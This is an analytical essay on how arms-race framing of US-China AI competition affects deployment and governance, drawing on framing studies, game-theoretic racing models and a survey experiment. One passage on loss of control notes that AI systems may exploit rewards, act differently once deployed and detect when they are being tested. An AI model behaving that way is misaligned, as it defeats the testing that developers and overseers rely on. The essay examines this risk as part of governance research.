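# Effects of arms-race framing on AI deployment and governance

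## What is an AI arms race, and is there one?

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up their military power in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. The textbook cases are the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, executives and journalists have also applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to the rivalry between the United States and China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing, "We are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence."

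Arms-race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states that one side must win, whether or not that description is accurate. A speaker can use it without mentioning weapons. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

In its strongest form, the arms-race framing becomes what international relations scholars call securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. In ordinary politics, officials weigh the delay from three more months of safety testing against the benefits. If the same officials believe that a hostile power will use those months to get ahead, the testing starts to seem like helping the enemy. This is why the framing matters for deployment, which is when a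 developer releases an AI system to the public, or an organisation or armed force starts using it. Deployment is hasty if it happens before the testing required by the deployer's own rules or by accepted practice for that use.

Describing AI development as an arms race can have effects even if the description is false. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race, and counted corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict among the dangers. Believing there is a race can also start one. Suppose American officials wrongly conclude that China has a crash programme to build the most powerful AI. They start a programme of their own and cut off China's supply of chips. Chinese officials, who had no such programme, now face a rival that has one and is trying to hold them back, so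 they start theirs. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues particularly fear this sequence. They doubt that China is racing today, but think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. After a few rounds of response, it is hard to tell how much of the rivalry came from the talk and how much already existed.

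### From the 2017 plan to the present

The phrase "AI arms race" was in use before the rivalry it now usually describes. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons, warning that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) begins his account with this letter.

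China became central to talk of an AI arms race in July 2017, when its State Council, or cabinet, announced the goal of making the country the world leader in AI, as *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) recounts. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in the slides of *AGI*, put Putin's remark next to the Chinese plan's line about building a "first-mover advantage", and the two are still often cited together. However, Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, found that the plan's target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 was only slightly more optimistic than commercial market forecasts.

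American officials gradually adopted the phrase "AI arms race". In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". By 2020 the Air Force's acquisition chief was warning of a "digital arms race with China". In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI and urged a large increase in public spending.

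In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, cite reports that the administration acted partly to secure a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. By then, technology companies were making the same argument in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes. The phrase "AI arms race" was so familiar by June 2026 that Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published an anthology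 against it, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*.

### How common the frame was

*Mainframes*, a 2020 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for the "competition frame". It defined this as any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies, military or not. The number of articles with the frame rose over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to argue for a change of course or mentioned it in order to criticise it. Most Americans who used it to argue for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

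In a much broader follow-up, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. To identify the competition frame, they looked for AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". For comparison, they tracked three other frames: that AI will put people out of work, make everyone rich, or produce killer robots.

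| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four frames, but it was still rare, as about 97 per cent of the AI articles used none of them. Its 1,702 occurrences include business rivalry as well as arms-race talk between states. Google was the organisation mentioned most in these articles, and more than a fifth of the occurrences (380) came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. The search rule can also undercount, because it misses passages with more than 20 characters between "AI" and "race".

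Both studies put the peak share in 2015, two years before Beijing's plan, so the plan cannot have started the arms-race framing. That peak rests on fairly few articles, though. The percentages for 2020 imply that nearly half of all the AI coverage in the corpus came from that year. Both studies also end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't show how people talk about AI now.

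### Does the description fit?

Scharre tested the phrase "AI arms race" against political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Wallace required abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations at the same time, driven by their rivalry rather than domestic politics. The rivals also had to have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, but in arms races as Wallace defined them, they grew by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 or 25.

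Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions of comparability and interdependence, but he argued that their spending does not qualify as an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment was far larger, but counting it would weaken the case for an *arms* race, because most of that money did not go into weapons.

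The spending figure is weaker evidence against an arms race than it seems, because Wallace's test concerns growth and 0.7 per cent is a level, for one country in one year. A small budget line can grow very fast. The arithmetic still supports Scharre as long as the line stays small, since 25 per cent growth on $5 billion adds $1.25 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of that year's defence budget, and nobody would notice that as an abnormal rise in military outlays. But the estimate is six years old and cannot rule out a race in 2026. AI is also harder to count than ships, because an AI system may be a few lines in a logistics budget. Rendall and colleagues make the same observation but draw a gloomier lesson, that rivals who cannot count each other's strength will reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

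Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. Countries that adopt such technologies early do gain power, but mostly indirectly, through economic growth. Between 1830 and 1890, national product per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 per cent in Russia, which was slow to industrialise, and military strength followed industrial growth. If AI works the same way, the country that uses it best in hospitals, offices and factories will gain the most, and a government that treats it as a weapon will put its effort in the wrong place. Critics writing in Lawfare add that a race implies a finish line, which AI competition lacks, and that AI knowledge leaks so fast that pulling ahead often speeds up the rival.

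This objection is right that "arms race" is the wrong name, but it is a weaker argument against the danger. General-purpose technologies are also used in weapons, and the chips that train a commercial model can train a military one. Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and he did not think it harmless. His main example is speed. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, "even if they're bad" decisions. Each side automates to keep up with the other, neither gains an advantage, and both lose some control over their own forces. Scharre acknowledged that this resembles an arms race in the biological sense, in which predators and prey evolve escalating adaptations to each other.

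In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter find a middle ground between the two labels, according to a summary from PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group to which Schmid and Reuter belong. Governments treat innovation as a contribution to national security and mix economic and security interests with a desire for status. They rarely take the chances they have to cooperate across borders. A German companion piece, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025), argues that the arms-race metaphor distorts how AI develops and proposes "geopolitical innovation race" instead. The new name fits the evidence better, but it would hardly calm anyone, since an innovation race that governments regard as a matter of national security can justify exceptional measures just as well.

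### Is China racing to AGI?

The American arms-race narrative is mostly about AGI and what would happen if China built it first. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is the best-known attack on that narrative. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one, because people in China do not describe AI development in those terms and nearly all promotion of the idea comes from the West.

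Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and regard current methods as promising but probably inadequate. The top leadership had not made AGI a national target but had promoted the AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. They found no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

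The National People's Congress approved China's 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, after his thesis appeared, and the plan mostly supports it. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes a shift from the previous plan, which treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, to one that centres on putting it to productive use. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also reads the plan as a programme for adoption. The plan mentions AGI, for the first time in a major national policy document since a Politburo session in 2023, but only in a call for "exploring pathways" towards it. AI Safety in China cautions that the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without the connotations of the English term "AGI". Xinhua, the state news agency, nevertheless used the stronger translation, "artificial general intelligence", in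 its English-language report *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

The computing plans are harder to interpret. The plan, in Euclera's English translation, includes high-performance AI chips and a nationwide computing network, and Paul Triolo, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), points to a proposal to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters. These could serve a push for AGI. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer interprets the network as a way to make better use of scarce resources. She says American export controls have left China short of advanced chips, so planners want to pool computing power and send work to half-idle data centres. She cites figures that put China's use of cloud computing at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Governments racing toward a single goal do not usually start by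 making existing data centres more efficient, though a government short of chips might have to.

The plan's tone offers more support for the other side. Martin Chorzempa, also in the DigiChina forum, counts 52 mentions of AI, against six in the 2021 plan. (AI Safety in China counts 30, evidently using a different method, but also sees AI rising sharply in importance.) He finds military metaphors and talk of winning the "strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition", and judges the plan strikingly similar to the American one in treating AI as crucial to strategic competition. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures", which is almost word for word the vocabulary of securitisation. In Euclera's translation, though, the corresponding promise of "unconventional measures" covers integrated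 circuits, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields where China depends on other countries. The separate section on AI does not include that promise.

### The strongest case for a race

The best argument that a race exists is that each government now responds to the other, and this argument does not depend on AGI. Triolo notes that Chinese officials wrote the previous plan before Washington's sweeping chip controls and within a familiar modernisation framework; the new one is sharper, more concerned with security and much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks. Washington restricted chips because it feared Chinese AI, and Beijing responded with a drive to do without American chips. An arms race requires this kind of reaction, though so far it is clearest in semiconductors.

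Both countries also have military AI programmes. Janes reports that China's Five-Year Plan prioritises the armed forces' transition to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Pentagon adopted its own AI strategy in January 2026. Two modernising militaries do not yet amount to an arms race by Wallace's standard, but they do make a security dilemma likely.

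The gap between the two countries' models has also narrowed. In 2023 the United States was far ahead, with $67.2 billion of private AI investment against China's $7.8 billion and 61 notable models against 15, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American systems by some months. Copying may explain part of this. The USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, reports accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai relied on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A firm that does this can stay close behind a leader, but it still needs a leader to learn from. The narrow gap shows that the United States has a serious competitor, but not what that competitor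 is trying to achieve.

The argument that China is not racing also has weaknesses. It relies on public documents, and a secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". They also observe that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, though *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions reports that Chinese AI leaders were warned against travelling to the United States. Much of the literature, including the passage in Rendall and colleagues, traces back to Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it provides less independent support than it appears to. The readings of the Five-Year Plan are valuable partly because they come from other people.

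Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can currently tell whether China prefers to spread AI through its economy or does so because export controls leave it little choice. If export controls are the reason, China might race to AGI once it had plenty of chips. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the contest will intensify as AGI comes closer. For now, the public evidence points to a real and hardening strategic competition, but it does not show that both sides are racing to AGI. Nor has anyone shown the abnormal military spending that would make this an arms race in the usual sense.

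### Three contests under one name

Much of this disagreement arises because people use "AI arms race" to mean several different competitions. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides listed national strategies, recruiting research talent, business applications and military uses as separate competitions. Three of these matter most here.

The term "AI arms race" literally describes the military contest, in which armed forces compete to field AI that works in war. Any advantage comes at someone's expense, and the security dilemma applies fully. The national-economic contest is over which countries build and use AI most productively. It includes China's AI+ programme and most of what American politicians mean by "winning", although it has no end point at which a country wins, and both economies can grow at once.

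In the commercial contest, companies compete for customers, researchers, capital and the prestige of having the best model. This contest is the easiest of the three to observe, and it is mostly not between countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the race to AGI is real, but that American companies are running it against each other, with China as the justification.

People confuse the three races because they involve the same firms and chips, but a move that helps in one can hurt in another. Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This benefits Nvidia commercially, and an official who wants the world to run on American technology can defend it too. But to anyone who believes in a military race to AGI, it gives the rival the chips it lacks. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the American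 government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race.

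## How could talk of a race lead to hasty deployment?

Talk of a race can lead to hasty deployment only if it changes what an executive, minister or commander believes, so that skipping a test looks worthwhile. David Abel's *AAAI 2018 Notes* lists the dangers that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh described when they presented their paper in February 2018. Rhetoric alone hinders broad debate and can start a real race. Corner-cutting and conflict are dangers when there is a race as well as rhetoric. If somebody then wins, power becomes concentrated and open to abuse.

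On that account, talk of a race leads to hasty deployment indirectly, by starting or speeding up a race that then makes safety worse. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a critical review of ethics guidelines, leaves out the middle step and holds that a race makes technical precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Scharre, in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), also blamed the narrative itself for adding new risks. Both accounts need a reason why a competent person who hears that there is a race would accept a danger they would otherwise refuse. The best-known explanation is a short piece of game theory.

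### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

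The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Other teams' safety levels do not affect these odds. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

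Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as possible without losing. Suppose it chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful, which means a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI will work. If the follower stays behind instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). The two options are equally good when

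s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

If the leader chooses a safety level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the two teams, the follower gains by undercutting it, so the leader has to give up some precautions to stay in front. At Δ/e, the follower gains nothing by cutting further, so the leader can stop giving up precautions. When the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose total safety and still win.

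With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety settles at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but it gets the same 0.2 by letting the leader win, because it values the leader's 0.4 chance of success half as much as its own. Suppose a year of hostile speeches then raises enmity to 1. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Neither team's technology has changed, and the leader gains nothing from the extra risk because it would have won anyway.

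The same speeches also remove the follower's reason to accept limits. At the lower enmity, both teams would welcome an inspector who could hold them to total safety, because the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. When enmity is 1, the follower gets nothing with or without the inspector.

Talk of a race can do equal damage by making the lead look smaller. If enmity stays at 0.5 but both teams believe the lead is 0.1, safety again falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is again 80 per cent. This goes slightly beyond the original model, in which everyone knows the true lead. If only the leader is mistaken, it cuts safety needlessly, because its rival would not have undercut it at 0.4.

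Real race rhetoric includes both claims that encourage haste and claims that leave room for caution. Transformer quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. Taken literally, this makes a Chinese victory worse than any accident, which in the model means enmity is above 1. Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" also makes coming second seem worse. But Rendall and colleagues also quote Trump insisting that America is "leading China, and all others", and in the model a leader who believes that has more room for caution. Claims that the rival is close behind or that its success would be a catastrophe are therefore more harmful than boasts about being ahead.

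The claim that a rival is close may be true. If so, an accurate intelligence report lowers safety as much as a false alarm would, and the framing is not to blame. Enmity, however, is an attitude, so speeches can change it directly.

### More teams and more information

The danger also depends on how much the teams know and how many there are. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. Both safety levels are capped at 1, which is total safety. If every capability is public, the leader's safety is Δ/e as before, and the overall risk is an average over the leads that chance might produce.

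The quantity µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the better team usually wins and cutting corners helps little. When µ is close to zero, a small cut in precautions decides the race, and the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 0.5.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
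|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Only their own | 78% | 83% | 86% | 92% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 83% | 92% |

More enmity increases the danger in every case. Going from two teams to five also increases it, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is seldom weak. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

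A stranger result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, because they cannot tell when a race is close and so do not react to it. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a rival right behind it knows that it has to cut safety precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this knowledge an information hazard, meaning that it does harm by spreading. This is awkward for AI, where companies publish test scores with every release and governments spy on each other's laboratories. They suggested that teams should share more when capability and enmity are low and keep secrets when either is high. They also admitted that secrecy makes trust harder to build, and that without trust enmity is unlikely to fall.

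*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more relevant to hasty deployment because it concerns states that use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. The result depends on what the state that is behind, the laggard, chooses to do. If the rivalry is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivalry is bitter and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of gaining an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

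In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a smaller lead always makes the leader less safe. Hostility is dangerous in both models, but they differ on whether a narrow gap is worse than no gap. This difference matters for the chip controls, which try to keep China behind. If the later model is right and relations become hostile enough, keeping a capable rival a few months behind could be one of the more dangerous policies available.

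### The dangers of racing to superintelligence

Armstrong and colleagues treat disaster as a single number. Rendall and colleagues describe three forms it might take in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI.

Losing the race is the danger least related to deployment. At most one country can win, and nobody can guarantee that it will be the United States. Someone who already believes in the race will probably take this as a reason to go faster.

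War could come about in several ways. The pressure to automate that Scharre described leaves less time for decisions in a crisis. A state that is losing ground might be tempted to let AI take part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. Such hasty deployment could be disastrous if the AI missed something in a crisis that a human officer would have understood. Neither side can count the other's AI, so both might expect to win. A state that saw its rival's AI suddenly start to improve itself might also attack before the gap became permanent.

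The authors have doubts about that last step, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless. But the authors also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a crisis could already lead to war.

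Loss of control is the danger most closely tied to haste. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act differently once it is in use. Recent models can often detect when they are being tested. A race leaves developers less time to find such problems. Rendall and colleagues add that racing would draw people and money away from safety research, make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together, and encourage secrecy that keeps the public from debating the risks.

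Hasty deployment can also result from what decision theorists call the unilateralist's curse. If several groups can each take a risky step and they honestly disagree about how risky it is, the least cautious group decides for everyone. A 2020 count found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The curse can arise even when the groups are not hostile to each other, so calmer language would not remove it.

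Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. Schmidt had chaired the commission behind the 2021 warning about China, and Wang, according to Transformer, had argued for years that America must win at all costs. People who talk about a race can evidently see the danger, but this does not seem to have stopped them from talking about one.

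### Does safety cost speed?

All of this depends on a trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues assume one. Rendall and colleagues assert that unsafe AGI is faster and easier to develop than safe AGI, and support this with one unpublished paper from 2022.

If each unit of safety reduces speed by only k units for both teams, the derivation gives a safety level of Δ/(ke). In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. If enmity then doubles, safety falls back to 0.4. Safety techniques that slow teams less can therefore offset a good deal of hostile talk, and if safety did not slow teams at all, such talk could do no harm in this way.

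Developers want to know if a chatbot ignores instructions or a drone cannot find its target, and finding those faults early usually saves time. But checking whether a model would help someone make a weapon can delay a release by weeks without making the product any better for the paying customer, and most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. A race is therefore likely to cut back checks like this much more than tests of whether the product works.

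Some experts think that companies already behave this way. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, predicted that companies would release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Another revised their scores after reading colleagues' comments, because severe harms seemed to result from competition and corner-cutting. A third thought that industry could do "very easy things" to cool the race, so safety would take little effort. These opinions are anonymous, and the first blames market forces, which would put pressure on companies even without talk of a race with China.

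### Does the first to arrive take the prize?

The case for racing is strongest if the winner gains a lasting, overwhelming advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote before co-writing the Rendall paper, argues that coming second is much less bad if AI does not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. In the earlier model's terms, this is an argument that enmity should be low, because a rival's success would leave the loser in a tolerable position.

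The winner of an AI race might not take everything. Lawfare's critics observe that AI products have few of the network effects that help a first mover keep its lead, such as people joining a social network because others are already on it. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short. Rendall and colleagues still think a decisive advantage is possible, because an AI that improved itself could pull far ahead before anyone copied it. Nobody can settle this by looking at today's market, because no such AI exists.

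Two companies that are almost level can run large risks even over a small prize, because safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity. If enmity is only 0.1 but the lead is 0.02, safety is still only 0.2.

Companies also have their own reasons to fear coming second. Elon Musk said, in remarks that the Future of Life Institute quoted, "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." Losing can bankrupt a company even if its country survives comfortably. For a firm, the enmity in the model may therefore come mostly from investors and customers, and speeches about China would add little to it.

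The researcher Katja Grace also questioned the benefit of winning in a 2023 Time article. One side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, she argued, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be a losing move. Whether it is depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. Calling AI development a race doesn't answer these questions, so anyone who cites the race as a reason to hurry needs to address them.

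### Do leaders believe their own rhetoric?

The model also assumes that teams act on their real preferences, and a speech is weak evidence of those preferences. Rendall and colleagues think some people who promote the race probably believe in it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat from China. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies inflated foreign threats.

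Talk of a race can lead to haste even if the speakers are insincere and it does not change their own enmity. A company that wants to release early for commercial reasons can tell regulators and its own safety staff that a delay would help Beijing. This excuse makes it easier to release early. It can work without a real race or a decisive advantage, as long as the regulators and staff accept it.

A post from AI Impacts, a research group, says listeners should question talk of a race, because whether people are racing is a separate matter from whether the incentives make racing the best move. If someone says they must risk your family's lives to win a chess championship with extremely high stakes, it matters a great deal whether the championship exists. Believing that rivals are committed to winning also gives people a reason to stop trying to coordinate with them.

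Foreign governments also hear American speeches about a race, and they cannot tell which are sincere. A slogan that a California company invented to avoid regulation could be enough to set off a security dilemma. The contributors to the Cambridge anthology have this in mind when they warn, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. When it does, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's first kind of danger turns into their second.

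### When fear of a rival makes AI safer

Fear of a rival can also make caution possible. The best-known argument for this comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". As Rendall and colleagues describe the plan, America would get ahead, use part of its lead to make AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

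The formula supports the first part of this. With enmity at 0.5, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the leader's chance of disaster from 60 per cent to zero. But the model assigns the lead at random, while a real country has to race to get it. If it skips precautions on the way or frightens its rival into a crash programme, it may lose the safety it hoped to gain. The leader also has to use its lead to slow down and take precautions. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model does so automatically because it knows the exact chance of disaster and wants to avoid it, but a government that thinks the risk is negligible would keep going.

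Rendall and colleagues also object on political grounds. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would neither attack before America reached superintelligence nor refuse the safety regime afterwards. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The plan also needs a government that cares about safety, and in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want. This last objection might not apply to a later administration, but the others still would.

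In Perry World House's collection, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If the worst period is the one in which nobody knows who is ahead, there is some reason to get through it quickly. But the benefit depends on the resulting AI being safe.

Rivals have more often invested in precautions that also protect themselves. A government that fears theft will guard its models, and an army that expects to fight has reason to want reliable weapons. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It shared information about them with the Soviet Union because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Rendall and colleagues think that AI safety research could spread in the same way, because no state gains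 if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. In the model, this would make safety less burdensome for both teams, even if they disliked each other.

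## What do experiments, polls and simulation games show?

Game theory can explain how talk of a race might lead to haste, but it can't show whether people respond that way. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same situation to two groups, as a race to one and in neutral terms to the other, and compare their choices. The closest study to this is a 2018 survey experiment on American adults.

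### Three messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed the experiment as part of a larger survey, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2019) published the following year. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 of them to resemble the adult population in age, gender, race and education.

Every participant in GovAI's experiment read that, according to "leading analysts", an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda (*Appendix B* gives the exact wording). A control group of about 500 people read nothing more, while three other groups of about the same size each read one further message.

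The nationalist message argued that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The war-risks message warned that both countries might race to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated that warning word for word but quoted Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking feared a catastrophe but also thought that researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

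Participants then rated two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

| Group | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Invest: mean | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree | Cooperate: mean |
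|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% | 16% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 19% | 0.46 |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% | 16% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% | 15% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risks message had a clear effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. This figure is the relative fall in the mean, from 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale four points wide, not the share of supporters who changed their minds. The share who agreed fell by 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6. The means are calculated from the published percentages, with each "don't know" counted as the overall average, as GovAI did.

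Even this small effect may be due to chance. The experiment compared three messages with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect, six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The common-humanity group also read the same warning, and its support for military investment did not fall, though this may be because Musk's quotation was more frightening or because Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning.

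The nationalist message is the closest to what American politicians say about AI, and it had no detectable effect on either answer. This does not show that race rhetoric is ineffective, because all four groups, including the control group, first read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment compares messages within the arms-race framing, so it cannot detect whether that opening sentence itself raised support for military AI.

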